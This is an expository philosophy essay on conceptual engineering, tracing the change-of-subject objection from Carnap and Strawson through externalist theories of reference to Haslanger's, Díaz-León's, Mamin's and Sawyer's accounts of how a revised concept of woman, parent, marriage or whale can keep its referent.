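# Reference-preserving replies to the change-of-subject objection in conceptual engineering

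## The objection that a revised concept changes the subject

Conceptual engineering is the part of philosophy that assesses concepts, or the meanings of words, and proposes better ones. Its practitioners ask how well a concept such as knowledge, race or marriage serves people's purposes for it, and they recommend changes where it serves them badly. Scientists do similar work. When astronomers discovered Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto, no accepted definition of "planet" settled whether it was the tenth. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition that excluded both Eris and Pluto.

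A proposal of this kind faces the change-of-subject objection that a revised concept is about something else and so cannot answer the original question. Here, the original question was about planets as people then understood the word, but the answer is about planets under a new definition. People who give a reference-preserving reply hold that the original and revised concepts refer to the same thing, and that the revision corrects what people believed about it. How far such replies succeed depends on what makes a word refer to one thing and not another. That question played little part in the quarrel between Rudolf Carnap and P. F. Strawson that began the dispute.

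### FISH and PISCIS

Carnap called the method at issue explication, by which he meant replacing an inexact concept with an exact and fruitful one. He gave his fullest account of it in the opening chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950).

One of Carnap's standard examples is the concept FISH (capitals mark concepts). He understood the everyday concept to mean roughly an animal that lives in water, so it included whales and seals. Zoologists kept the word but redefined it, and Carnap called the new concept PISCIS to avoid confusion. PISCIS covers cold-blooded aquatic vertebrates that breathe through gills, so it excludes whales, which are warm-blooded and have lungs.

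Zoologists could have written an equally exact definition that included whales. They preferred PISCIS because cold-blooded vertebrates with gills have more in common than animals that live in water, so the concept supports more generalisations. Carnap called this virtue fruitfulness, and it was one of four requirements he placed on a replacement concept. The new concept should also be similar enough to the old one to serve in most of the cases where people used the old one, have exact rules of use, and be as simple as the other requirements allow. All four requirements come in degrees, and Carnap gave fruitfulness enough priority over similarity to permit considerable differences between the two concepts. He also held that, because the old concept is inexact, a replacement can only be more or less satisfactory, not strictly right or wrong.

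Carnap held that people who once called whales fish were speaking correctly, given what the word then meant. On his view, discoveries about animals motivated a change in the rules of language, and zoologists did not refute an old opinion that whales are fish. Some evidence supports him. The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?* cites a popular sense of "fish" in the *Oxford English Dictionary*, any animal living exclusively in the water, which would explain names like "starfish" and "cuttlefish". But the same essay notes that most people would firmly refuse to count a starfish as a fish. So ordinary speakers do not consistently follow the water rule now, and it is hard to be sure that they ever did.

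Carnap required little similarity between a concept and its replacement. In *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, Brun (2015) considers several ways of stating the requirement in terms of the things a concept applies to, and rejects them all. Even requiring some overlap is too strict. Mathematicians can identify the number two with Zermelo's set {{Ø}} or with von Neumann's set {Ø, {Ø}}. These sets are different, so the number two cannot be both of them, yet either can stand in for it in a mathematical theory. On Brun's reading, a replacement is similar enough if it can be used in place of the old concept in the contexts that matter. Carnap's method therefore does not guarantee that the new concept refers to what the old one did, and a philosopher who promises this is adding to the method.

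### Strawson's complaint and Carnap's answer

Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, attacked explication in a 1963 volume of essays on Carnap's work, which included replies by Carnap. Strawson thought that philosophical puzzles typically arise from everyday concepts and should be treated by describing how those concepts work. He thought that offering a scientific definition to someone with such a puzzle was a plain misunderstanding, like handing a physiology textbook to a man who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the workings of the human heart. Laying down rules for scientific concepts, he wrote, "is not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject".

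Carnap replied by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many purposes but too crude for some. Those jobs call for a more specialized tool, such as a chisel or a microtome, which cuts tissue thin enough for the microscope. A bacteriologist who uses a microtome is not evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. The comparison reflected Carnap's low opinion of the problems Strawson wanted to save. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, he believed that many traditional problems are products of vague and ambiguous language. On this view, if such a problem disappears when restated precisely, it was a confusion and philosophers have lost nothing.

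The philosopher Patrick Maher pointed out a weakness in the pocketknife comparison, and Pinder (2018) takes it up in *On Strawson’s critique of explication as a method in philosophy*. Strawson's philosopher is more like a person who wants to learn the proper use of a pocketknife than like the bacteriologist, whose problem is not about the knife. A microtome helps the bacteriologist, but it does not help someone learn to use a pocketknife.

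Pinder also argues that the slogan about changing the subject leaves out most of what Strawson said. For Strawson, a typical philosophical problem is a paradox, in which steps that all look sound lead to an unacceptable conclusion. Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Warmth and coldness exclude each other, and there seems to be no reason to say that only Jessica or only Luke is wrong. It appears to follow that the plate is neither warm nor cold, and has no property of that kind. To solve the problem, a philosopher has to find the faulty step and explain why it looked sound.

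Suppose we now replace WARM and COLD with TEMPERATURE, which a thermometer measures. The paradox no longer arises, because a thermometer reading need not match anyone's sensations, and if Jessica and Luke disagree about the temperature, at least one of them is mistaken. But the replacement does not explain why the original argument was tempting, or show that people can be mistaken about warmth as they can be about temperature. This objection is more precise than the complaint that the new concept is different. The new concept has a narrower purpose than the old one, and the puzzle came from the old concept's wider purposes, so a philosopher who makes the switch abandons the puzzle.

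Strawson was less critical of replacements designed to stay close to the everyday concept. He allowed that they might help, but only if someone explained exactly how the new concept resembles the old one, and he thought the help would come mainly from that explanation.

Pinder accepts a qualified version of this objection. A philosopher who entirely replaces a puzzling concept with one built for science will typically have changed the subject. But if the old concept stays in use beside the new one, the philosopher can prove something about the new concept and then argue by analogy to a conclusion about the old one, which justifies introducing the new concept.

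A qualification in Pinder's paper bears directly on the reference-preserving replies. Strawson's argument assumes that the problem lies in the concept, but a philosopher might care instead about what the concept is about, such as knowledge rather than the concept KNOWLEDGE. In Carnap's comparison, this philosopher is studying the bacteria, so Maher's criticism no longer applies. The philosopher can then adopt a new concept, as a scientist can adopt a new instrument, provided that it is about the same thing as the old one.

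### The objection in its modern form

Contemporary philosophers have mostly dropped Strawson's view of what philosophy is for but kept his charge that revising a concept changes the subject. Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, states the charge without relying on a theory of paradox: if one person asks about the Fs and another replies with a truth about the Gs, the question remains unanswered. In this form, the objection threatens any revision of a concept, whatever its purpose.

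Some revisions look harmless. Botanists define "berry" so that bananas and aubergines are berries and strawberries are not. That definition would not suit a cook, but as Brun remarks, this shows only that the botanist's concept is the wrong one for the kitchen. The charge is more serious when someone proposing a new concept claims to be answering the old question. Kocurek, in *What Topic Continuity Problem?*, imagines an engineer who hears philosophers asking what knowledge is and suggests revising the concept so that knowledge is justified true belief. Most philosophers think the existing concept requires more. Someone who happens to read the right time off a stopped clock has a justified true belief about the time but does not know the time. A critic can fairly say that the engineer has described something other than what the philosophers were asking about.

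Kocurek sets the objection out as two arguments with a common beginning. Both rely on a distinction between revising a concept, where one and the same concept survives the change, and replacing it, where a different concept takes over. The first argument concludes that conceptual engineering cannot be done:

1. To engineer a concept is only ever to replace it.
2. To replace a concept is to change the topic.
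3. Engineering a concept requires keeping the topic.
4. So conceptual engineering is impossible.

The second argument starts from the same two premises, but its third premise is that changing the topic is bad, so it concludes that conceptual engineering is bad. The reasoning is that giving an old word a new concept doesn't help people who had questions about the old concept, and is likely to confuse or even deceive.

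The two arguments need separate answers. Several philosophers grant that engineering always changes the topic but defend it because the new topic is better to discuss, which answers the second argument. Others, including Kocurek, reject premise 2 and hold that a replacement can be used to discuss the topic people were already discussing. Sally Haslanger, Sarah Sawyer and Derek Ball have all defended versions of the reference-preserving reply, and Kocurek's paper lists them among the opponents of premise 1.

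A reference-preserving reply can attack either premise 1 or premise 2, depending on what a concept is. If a concept's identity depends on what it refers to, then a revised concept with the same reference is the same concept. Nothing has been replaced, so premise 1 is false. If instead, as Brun holds, a concept is a term together with rules for using it, then new rules make a new concept, and premise 1 is true more or less by definition. The defender then has to say that the two concepts share a topic because they refer to the same thing, which makes premise 2 false. It is not obvious that the choice matters much, since both replies need the claim that reference stayed the same while the account of the thing changed.

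### What reference is, and what might fix it

Understanding that claim requires a few terms from the philosophy of language. Reference is the relation between a word or concept and what it stands for, as "Paris" refers to a city and "water" to a liquid. The extension of a word is the set of things it applies to, so the extension of "planet" under the 2006 definition includes Mars and excludes Pluto. The intension of a word is the rule that gives its extension in every possible situation, which Kocurek describes as a mapping from possible worlds to extensions. For any way the world might have been, the intension of "planet" gives the set of things that would then have been planets.

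Two expressions can have the same extension but different intensions. Suppose every animal with a heart has kidneys, and vice versa. "Animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" then apply to the same animals, but they differ in intension because there could have been an animal with one organ and not the other.

Semantics, in this sense, specifies a word's reference, extension and intension. Metasemantics explains why the word has them, such as which facts about speakers, their history or their surroundings make "water" refer to that liquid.

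Carnap's verdict on the whales relies on the metasemantic assumption that the rule speakers follow settles what their word applies to. On this assumption, whales belonged to the extension of "fish" when the rule was roughly "animal that lives in water", and the extension changed when the rule did. Applied generally, the assumption makes the change-of-subject objection very hard to resist, because anyone who rewrites a word's accepted definition in earnest will usually end up talking about something else.

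Semantic externalism is the view that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, such as the nature of the samples or how other people use the word. Philosophers began to take it seriously largely because of three arguments from the 1970s.

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical composition, abbreviated XYZ. The liquid looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the relevant chemistry, speakers on both would have associated the same description with the word "water". Putnam judged that they nevertheless referred to different liquids, H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because they used the word for the liquid in their local samples and for anything with the same underlying nature. An Earth speaker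 in 1750 who called XYZ "water" would therefore have been mistaken, though nobody at the time could have shown it.

Saul Kripke had argued for a similar conclusion about names in lectures of 1970, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke asked his audience to suppose that an obscure man named Schmidt did the work and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript. If a name referred to whoever fits the description speakers have in mind, these people would be referring to Schmidt when they said "Gödel". But it seems clear that they would be saying something false about Gödel. Kripke proposed instead that a name's reference passes along a chain of communication. Someone gives a person a name, and others pick it up, intending to use it for the same person. The name still refers to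 that person even when speakers have false beliefs about them. Kripke extended the idea to words for natural kinds, such as "gold" and "tiger".

Tyler Burge turned from physical surroundings to social ones in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979). He imagined a patient who has had arthritis for years, knows many ordinary truths about it, and comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same bodily history and inner life, in a community whose doctors apply "arthritis" to ailments of the thigh as well. There the man's word does not mean arthritis, and his belief may well be true, because other people in his community use the word differently.

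All three arguments appeal to intuitive judgements about imaginary cases, which a determined opponent can reject. Anyone who accepts them has an alternative to Carnap's account of the whales. Perhaps people used "fish" for creatures like the cod and herring in their nets, and for anything else of the same kind. If so, whales were never in the word's extension, the people who called them fish were wrong, and zoologists corrected an error of fact. The historical record of what people said about whales fits both accounts, which differ in their metasemantics.

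Externalism alone does not answer the objection. Pinder considers a philosopher who accepts externalism, wants to understand knowledge itself, and replaces the concept KNOWLEDGE outright. This philosopher can still be accused of changing the subject unless there is good evidence that the new concept refers to the same thing as the old one. Getting that evidence may require an independent grasp of what knowledge is, in which case the replacement has contributed little. Chemists mostly avoid this difficulty because they can analyse a sample of what people call "water", but it is much less clear what a philosopher could analyse as a sample of knowledge.

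The difficulty is greater for social concepts, which many conceptual engineers most want to change. In Putnam's example, a whole community does not know what its word refers to, but the word refers to a chemical kind whose structure was there for chemists to discover. Burge's example depends on social practice, which seems closer to how "marriage" works, but only the patient is mistaken, and the doctors are right. A philosopher who says that the accepted account of marriage or race is false is usually claiming that nearly everyone, including experts, is wrong about something their own practices help to create. Neither example alone covers such a case. Haslanger has argued that externalism still extends to social kinds, and the reference-preserving replies depend on whether some such extension works. If people could be wrong for centuries about what water is and still refer to it, they might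 be wrong about marriage or race in the same way.

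## Haslanger: the revised analysis shows what the word already referred to

Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made the best-known attempt to apply externalism to social kinds. In 2000 she proposed a definition of "woman" that she openly presented as a revision of the ordinary concept. By 2005 she was arguing that such a definition might describe what people were already talking about. In later papers she distinguishes such cases from those in which the content of a concept really changes.

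### The definition of 2000

People who ask what gender is may want different things. Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, distinguished three projects. A conceptual project asks what our concept of gender is, and answers by reflecting on cases and principles. A descriptive project asks what kind of thing, if any, our talk of gender tracks, which usually takes empirical work. An ameliorative project asks what the concept is for and which concept would do that job best. (She called it "analytical" at the time and renamed it later.)

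Her own project was ameliorative, and the job was to help in the fight against injustice. She wanted a concept that picks out a pattern of subordination, so that people can describe the pattern and explain it. In her chapter of *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*, a collection that Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett (2020) edited, she restates the definition roughly as follows. A person is a woman in a given social context if and only if:

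1. the person systematically occupies a subordinate position there in some respect (economic, political, legal or social), and
2. the dominant ideology marks the person as a target for this treatment, by way of bodily features, observed or imagined, that people take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction.

The definition of "man" is the same, with privilege in place of subordination. Having a female body is not sufficient for being a woman in this sense, because a female might hold no subordinate position, and it is not necessary, because someone might be mistaken for female and subordinated for that reason. Haslanger also accepts that a just society would contain no women or men, though it would still contain females and males. People there would need these concepts only to understand the past, as historians now need "spinster".

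Few speakers would recognise this analysis as what they mean by "woman", and Haslanger herself raised the change-of-subject objection to it. People use everyday vocabulary to ask what gender is, and she wrote that revisionary projects "are in danger of providing answers to questions that weren't being asked".

Haslanger's modest answer at the time was that ordinary concepts are vague, so a theorist has some room to stretch or shrink them. She held that taking over an existing word is semantically legitimate if the word keeps its central functions, for example if it still helps to organise or explain the core phenomena people ordinarily use it to describe. She added a political condition about the goals and likely effects of taking over the word. She used "woman" rather than a new term because she wanted readers who think of being a woman as a natural fact about themselves to see the social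 arrangements behind it, and she thought a new term would not have that effect.

None of this requires the old and new concepts to have the same reference. In 2000, Haslanger said she was not prepared to defend the claim that talk of gender and race is "really" about her social kinds, but in 2005 she began to defend something close to it.

### Manifest, operative and target concepts

Haslanger (2005), in *What Are We Talking About?*, starts with an example. Her son's school district counted pupils as tardy if they reached their homeroom after the 8:25 bell. One Wednesday when the family was running late, her son told her not to worry. On Wednesdays his teacher did not hand in the attendance sheet until after the first period, so anyone who arrived before then was counted as present.

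Haslanger calls the explicit, public concept that people think they are applying the manifest concept. For tardiness, this is arriving after 8:25. The operative concept is the one they apply in practice. In this classroom on a Wednesday, it was arriving after the attendance sheet had gone in. She later added the target concept, the one people ought to use given their legitimate purposes. A sensible school might want a concept of tardiness that excuses a child who arrives two minutes after the bell, while the others are still hanging up their coats.

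When the manifest and operative concepts differ, an analysis can conflict with nearly everyone's manifest concept and still be right about the operative one. Haslanger thinks we should expect this in politically charged cases, because ideology can mislead people about the content of their own thoughts. If so, speakers' surprise at a debunking analysis is not a strong objection to it.

But a gap between definition and practice does not by itself settle what a word refers to, and Haslanger declined to say whether the district or the classroom had the real definition of "tardy". She turned to Putnam, Kripke and Burge for a theory of reference, and generalised the account of natural kinds into what she calls objective type externalism. On this view, speakers fix a word's reference by pointing to paradigm cases, or by some similar means, and implicitly extend the word to everything of the same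 type. The word then refers to that type even if no one can say what makes something a member of it.

Haslanger adapts Putnam's account of "water" by replacing "natural kind" with "objective type", and the types can be social. She mentions "democracy" and "genocide" as words that an inquirer could study this way. Historians and social scientists would investigate what the paradigm cases share, as chemists did for "water", and their findings would take priority over intuitions about when to apply the word.

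The same reasoning applies to "woman". Speakers can point to many clear cases. If a position in a social hierarchy is what best unifies those cases, then "woman" refers to people in that position, even if almost every speaker would say that it refers to females. The 2000 definition can keep its wording, but it becomes a hypothesis about what the word refers to instead of a recommendation. In Burgess and colleagues' collection, Haslanger says that she came to think something like this about the dominant use of gender terms in the United States at the time.

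The move also goes beyond Burge's arthritis case, because experts can be as wrong as everyone else if the paradigms and their shared type fix the reference.

### "Parent" and the choice of paradigms

Haslanger's main illustration comes from a 2006 symposium in which the philosopher Jennifer Saul replied to her paper. American primary schools send memos to "parents" and hold a "Parent Night". In practice the memos are meant for whoever looks after the child, including step-parents, legal guardians, grandparents, aunts and older siblings. If asked what "parent" means, the staff would probably say "immediate progenitor", a biological concept. But they apply the word to primary caregivers, a social kind. Haslanger concludes that the staff have been expressing the concept of a primary caregiver without realising it. To give this analysis, she says, "is not to propose a new meaning, but to reveal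 an existing one".

This is a very direct form of the reference-preserving reply. If a critic complains that "primary caregiver" changes the subject, Haslanger can reply that the staff were already talking about caregivers and had misdescribed them. But Haslanger also says that the analysis reveals changes in our linguistic practices that we may not have noticed. If "parent" once referred only to progenitors, the analysis preserves its reference only as far back as the unnoticed change.

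Díaz-León (2012), in *Social Kinds, Conceptual Analysis, and the Operative Concept*, argues that "parent" is a poor analogue of "water". Speakers associate "water" with a rough description, such as the colourless, odourless stuff in rivers and lakes, and chemists find out what satisfies it. The school staff do not use "immediate progenitor" as a description and then learn from research that caregiving satisfies it. They have given a bad definition of a word they know how to use, and they could correct it by reflecting on whom they would welcome at Parent Night. Burge's patient could not have corrected himself by reflection, because it would not have told him how doctors use "arthritis".

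She adds that collecting paradigms might give Haslanger the wrong answer. Most of the commonly recognised cases of parents are biological parents, so the type they share is probably immediate progenitor.

Haslanger could reply with a point she made in 2005, that it may take sophisticated social theory to select the paradigms. A theorist could use such theory to justify including adoptive parents and step-parents from the start. Díaz-León grants that this is important but thinks it brings speakers' judgements back in, because the theorist needs them to decide which cases are paradigms and which of the types those cases share is the relevant one.

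Her objection weakens the analogy more than the conclusion about "parent". The staff's word may well refer to caregivers in those memos, whether they discover this by reflection or by research. But if the objection is right, the example does not show that a whole community can be ignorant of what its word for a social kind refers to, as everyone in 1750 was ignorant of the chemistry of water. Haslanger needs to show that such ignorance is possible for "woman" and "race".

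### Whether "woman" refers to a social position

Saul's 2006 reply focused on the analyses of gender and race. Among other things, she questioned whether ordinary speakers have concepts of gender and race. If most people use "woman" simply as a word for adult human females, it expresses a concept of sex, and there is no ordinary concept of gender whose hidden content the analysis could reveal. Haslanger herself had remarked in 2000 that outside a narrow part of academia, "gender" has become the polite way to talk about the sexes.

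An externalist can answer that Saul's doubt concerns the manifest concept, and that speakers may be tracking a social position while believing that they are tracking a sex. This answer needs evidence. The school example provided plenty, since the memos went to guardians who had no biological children. It is harder to find cases where subordination and sex diverge and people apply "woman" according to subordination. People call a queen a woman without asking whether anyone subordinates her. Haslanger's definition requires only subordination in some respect, so perhaps even a queen qualifies. But if practically every female qualifies, ordinary usage gives little reason to prefer the social account to the biological one.

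Haslanger (2013) responds to a related complaint from Charles Mills, a philosopher of race. The complaint is that race as a social category may at some times have existed without racism or subordination, and that a definition that makes hierarchy essential to race decides "by conceptual fiat" a question that only historical evidence can settle. On the externalist version of Haslanger's view, her definition is a claim about what the paradigm cases share rather than a stipulation, and historians could show that it is false.

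A biological property may also be the most objective type that the paradigms share. Haslanger knew that any set of paradigms falls under several types. She suggested that speakers may narrow the choice by having a kind of type in mind, such as a type of liquid or artwork, and that otherwise the word refers by default to the most objective shared type. Neither suggestion obviously supports her view. A biological realist will deny that speakers have a social type in mind, and will expect the default to be a biological type.

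Díaz-León comes to Haslanger's aid here, in her own chapter of the collection that Burgess and colleagues edited. She proposes what she calls a friendly modification. Finding out what a word refers to takes two steps:

1. Work out the core information that competent speakers associate with the word and would find very hard to give up.
2. Find out empirically which type, if any, fits that information and unifies the paradigms.

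Her example is "race". The philosopher Joshua Glasgow argues that, for ordinary speakers, races are groups whose members mostly share certain visible traits. Social groups of the sort Haslanger describes need not share such traits, so he concludes that "race" cannot refer to them. Díaz-León thinks Haslanger has little hope of answering this if she dismisses speakers' beliefs as irrelevant. If Haslanger accepts the first step, she can contest what the core information is. She can then argue that all the people whom speakers would call white share a social property but no significant biological one.

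Díaz-León also addresses objectivity, which she measures by explanatory usefulness, and argues that what is useful depends on the aims of the inquiry. Feminist theorists want to explain and resist the oppression of women, while biologists studying sex want to explain reproduction. The same paradigms could therefore yield a social type for the feminist theorists and a biological type for the biologists. On this account, moral and political considerations help determine which aims an inquiry should have, and so help determine even what a word already refers to.

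This defence lets speakers' firmest beliefs constrain reference, so those beliefs could also rule out the social account. If the core information about "woman" includes that women are female, Haslanger's definition fails at the first step. Making reference depend on the aims of inquiry helps her with the word "gender" as feminist theorists use it, which is Díaz-León's example. It helps less with ordinary speakers, most of whom have never engaged in feminist theory.

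Haslanger has since qualified her view for another reason. Some trans women cannot present as women, so nobody subordinates them on the basis of supposed female features, and they are not women under her 2000 definition. She now calls this exclusion a mistake. She still holds that her account captures something real about how the dominant practice sorts people, including its tendency to leave some women out. If so, the operative concept of woman is not the target concept, and an accurate account of what the word tracks would give us a reason to change what it tracks.

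### Improving our grasp of a concept

Herman Cappelen, also an externalist, objects that an analysis that reveals an existing meaning only describes it, whereas ameliorating a meaning requires improving it. If "parent" in the school memos already meant primary caregiver, Haslanger's analysis left the meaning unchanged and so improved nothing. Together with the change-of-subject objection, this presents her with a dilemma, since she changes the subject if the meaning changes and engineers nothing if it stays the same.

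Haslanger (2019), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, offers an answer by distinguishing two kinds of amelioration. She takes the content of a concept to be a division among all possible things, which is in effect the concept's intension. The content of DOG, for instance, divides all actual and possible dogs from everything else. To possess the concept is to have a set of capacities for handling information about dogs, and people who share the concept can differ greatly in those capacities. Haslanger and her dog's vet both have the concept DOG, with the same extension in every possible situation, but the vet can answer many more questions about dogs, so their conceptions differ.

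In epistemic amelioration, the content stays the same and people come to understand it better. They might learn that poverty takes different forms depending on age, gender and place, or find through first-hand experience that their reactions to poverty were inadequate. In semantic amelioration, the content changes, but Haslanger argues that the concept persists. For example, "lunch" once meant a light meal at any hour and now means a meal eaten around midday.

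Only epistemic amelioration preserves reference. It is also Haslanger's answer to Cappelen, since on this account the improvement is in people's understanding. This is a real improvement and does not change the subject, though whether it counts as conceptual engineering is partly a verbal question.

Haslanger illustrates this with a story about trees. Asha visits Massachusetts in the spring, where she loves the redbuds, whose pink flowers grow straight out of the bark. In the summer she visits Kentucky, where she enjoys the shade of a tree with broad, heart-shaped leaves that she knows as a spicewood. She does not know that redbuds and spicewoods are the same species, *Cercis canadensis*. One afternoon she sits under a spicewood with a friend, who remarks on the wonderful shade of the redbud.

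Before that afternoon, Asha thought that redbuds were not spicewoods. Since both words have the same content, she seems to have thought that a species was different from itself, even though she was ignorant rather than incoherent. To solve this puzzle, Haslanger borrows from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who observed that the truth of what someone says depends on the facts in two ways. The facts determine what the words mean, and then whether what the speaker said is true.

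Let w1 be the actual world, and let w2 be the world Asha thought she lived in, where "spicewood" names another species that looks like a redbud in summer, for which Haslanger invents the name *Cercis kentuckiense*. The table gives the content of "spicewood". Each row takes the word's meaning from one world, and each column is a world someone is using the word to describe.

| | Describing w1 | Describing w2 |
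|---|---|---|
| Meaning as in w1 | *C. canadensis* | *C. canadensis* |
| Meaning as in w2 | *C. kentuckiense* | *C. kentuckiense* |

The entries are the same along each row, because once the word has become the name of a species, it refers to that species whichever possibility we discuss. They vary down each column, because the word could have become the name of a different species. Asha was wrong about which row she was in. Over the iced tea, she learned that "spicewood" had referred to *Cercis canadensis* all along.

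The table also shows why the discovery was informative. The sentence "redbuds are spicewoods" is true in both worlds if we use the meanings it has in w1, and false in both if we use the meanings it has in w2. Asha learned the information on the diagonal, where we evaluate the sentence in each world using that world's own meanings and facts. Evaluated this way, the sentence is true in w1 and false in w2, so Asha could tell which world she was in when she heard it from a reliable friend.

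If "woman" works the same way, people who read and accept Haslanger's definition are in Asha's position. They thought they were in a world where the word refers to a biological kind, and they learn that they are in one where it refers to a social position. The table shows that this is coherent, but not which row we are in. To show that, Haslanger needs the independent evidence of shared reference that Pinder asked of externalists. Asha could check by watching a single tree from April to August. But the rival accounts of "woman" give the same verdict on nearly all the people anyone would point to, so observing the paradigms does not decide between them.

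Mamin, in *Sameness of Subject Matter in Conceptual Amelioration*, doubts that epistemic amelioration is a distinct category. He argues that every supposed case is either a change of content or an ordinary revision of belief. He imagines a creature that looks very much like a dog but does not belong to the species. A child would call it a dog and a vet would not, so they divide the possibilities differently, which is a difference of content by Haslanger's own definition. She could insist that both would count the creature as a dog, but then it is hard to see how the vet has the finer grasp. In the poverty case, people who learn that poverty takes different forms have learned something new about it. There is no need to say that anything has happened to their concept, and Haslanger gives no clear test for when a new belief amounts to an amelioration.

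The argument from the child assumes that what a person would pick out reveals the content of that person's concept. Mamin admits that the argument relies on his view of concepts as ways of thinking, a view Haslanger rejects. An externalist will say that the child is wrong about the creature, just as an Earth speaker in 1750 would have been wrong to call XYZ "water". On this view, the two share a concept and one of them misapplies it. This answer is a little harder for Haslanger to give because she describes having a concept as an ability to draw the relevant distinction, which the child seems to lack. She could reply that such abilities come in degrees, as she says elsewhere in the paper.

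Mamin has a better case about poverty. Epistemic amelioration does consist largely of revising beliefs, and Haslanger can admit this. The comparison with learning about poverty even helps her answer the change-of-subject objection, because nobody changes the subject by learning more about poverty. But it also revives Cappelen's complaint. Haslanger's best response is that a shared concept, as she understands it, includes socially approved habits of attention, inference and feeling, such as the association of pink with femininity. Changing those habits across a community takes more than informing people of a fact.

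### Changing the content: the metre and marriage

Haslanger thinks that a better grasp of a concept is sometimes not enough, and its content has to change. She offers the metre as a counterexample to critics who say that a concept has its content essentially, so that new content means a new concept.

Suppose people fix the length of a metre by a stick that happens to be exactly 39 inches long. Because not everyone has access to the stick, they redefine the metre by a physical phenomenon with a length of 39.3701 inches. It would be natural to say that they have corrected the metre rather than abandoned one concept for another. Haslanger notes that something similar has happened at least six times since 1798, in some cases with tiny adjustments of length. She concludes that we can reasonably say the concept METRE survived a change in its content, though we don't have to.

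Mamin replies that the new standards hardly changed the concept most people have. He notes that his room still measures five metres by four and that he will not replace his folding rulers. He suggests that ordinary speakers think of a metre partly as whatever length the experts say it is, and that this concept stays the same when the experts change their minds. People who work precisely enough for the new standard to matter have changed how they think, which on his view means that they have replaced their concept.

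Who is right depends on how we count concepts, but the reference of "metre" changes either way. In Haslanger's story, a rod that was exactly one metre long by the old stick is more than a third of an inch short of a metre by the new standard. The reference also changes on Mamin's deferential reading, since the experts now specify a different length. So semantic amelioration gives Haslanger a reason to deny that engineering a concept always means replacing it, but it is not a reference-preserving reply.

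She also concedes that the metre is a special case, because people stipulated its length for a known purpose, whereas nobody stipulated the content of MARRIAGE. For concepts like MARRIAGE she appeals to function, as several other philosophers do in different ways. Marriage has a place in a social system that organises intimacy, the care of children and the sharing of resources. She thinks it counts as the same concept if it goes on organising those things after its content expands to include same-sex couples.

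But she does not insist that this is what happened. The social, legal and religious concepts of marriage may always have had different contents, which people failed to notice while the three coincided. Or they may share a single content that has always included same-sex couples, in which case some churches and legislatures have misunderstood what marriage is. Or the content may have changed in some systems and not in others. The change corrects an old mistake about marriage only if the second possibility is true.

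Her discussion of the family, in the collection that Burgess and colleagues edited, shows that whether an amelioration is epistemic or semantic depends on how we describe the word's content. For generations Americans mostly applied "family" to a husband, his wife and her biological children. If the content was always ways of organising domestic life, they had overlooked many families, and including adoptive and same-sex families was an epistemic amelioration. If the content was what they conveyed to one another by the word, the amelioration was semantic. To identify the content, Haslanger draws on Laura and François Schroeter's theory that a word refers to whatever makes best sense of a community's practice with it, but she doubts that there is always a single best interpretation.

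Externalism also makes semantic amelioration difficult because, if reference depends on samples, history and the usage of others, a philosopher cannot change it by recommending a new definition. Cappelen argues in *Fixing Language* (2018) that the facts that determine meaning are largely unknown to us and out of our control, and that some of them lie in the past. Haslanger agrees that nobody controls the process, but replies that people can still influence it by accepting new paradigms and changing their practices, and that they do this through social movements rather than philosophy journals. Queer communities were treating same-sex couples as married before the law did, and she thinks this pressured legal and religious institutions to follow.

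These points may make semantic amelioration possible without giving Haslanger everything she wants from it. In a footnote to the 2020 chapter, she says that the content of "rape" has changed, but also that people who did not count a husband's forcing sex on his wife as rape were using the same concept and were wrong about rape. If the old content excluded such cases, a judge who said that no husband could rape his wife was speaking truly, given what the word then meant. Haslanger can still condemn the judge for using a concept with that content. But he was mistaken about rape only if his word already referred to something that included such cases, and a change of content does not establish that it did.

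## Sawyer and Mamin: the referent stays fixed while the word's coverage changes

A judge who said that no husband could rape his wife may have used the word "rape" just as his community did and still have been wrong about rape. Sarah Sawyer, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, can say this because she distinguishes what a word covers at a given time from what people use it to think about. Cyrill Mamin, a philosopher at Jena, makes the same distinction but disagrees with her about what a concept is.

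### Meanings and concepts

Sawyer (2018), in *The Importance of Concepts*, distinguishes a word's linguistic meaning from the concept it expresses, which is a component of thought. Philosophers often treat the two as the same thing, but Sawyer thinks that different facts fix them, so one can change while the other stays the same.

The linguistic meaning depends on how the community uses the word. Sawyer proposes that a word's meaning at a time is the description of its subject that members of the community would settle on if they talked the matter through, reflecting on cases and deferring to the most competent speakers. They may draw only on facts and theories that the most competent speakers accept at that time. Otherwise they could arrive at discoveries that nobody has made yet, and their description would no longer capture how people use the word. The meaning is not the sum of everyone's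 uses. If a sofa had to meet every condition that anyone attaches to "sofa", probably nothing would qualify, and if meeting any one person's conditions were enough, nobody could misuse the word.

Sawyer then defines a word's extension as whatever satisfies this description. Suppose people would once have settled on describing a whale as a very large, hairless fish with a blowhole. No such fish exists, so the word "whale" plausibly had an empty extension, even though the people who used it were hunting whales. She admits this sounds wrong, but says that is only because we confuse the word's meaning with the concept.

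The subject of the hunters' thoughts depends on their concept, and a concept's identity depends on the thinker's relation to an objective property in the world. The hunters dealt with whales, so they had the concept WHALE and held a false belief about whales. In a world where the animals with blowholes really were fish, people would have given the same description, and their word would have had the same linguistic meaning, but they would have been thinking about a different kind of animal.

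Sawyer reinterprets Putnam's Twin Earth in the same way. Until chemists analysed the two liquids, "water" had the same meaning and extension on both planets, although people on each planet were thinking about a different liquid. The chemists' discoveries changed the word's meaning but not its subject. She thinks Putnam failed to distinguish two outside influences, the experts speakers defer to and the world itself. These can conflict, because real experts make mistakes. She therefore holds that society influences meaning, while the world influences concepts.

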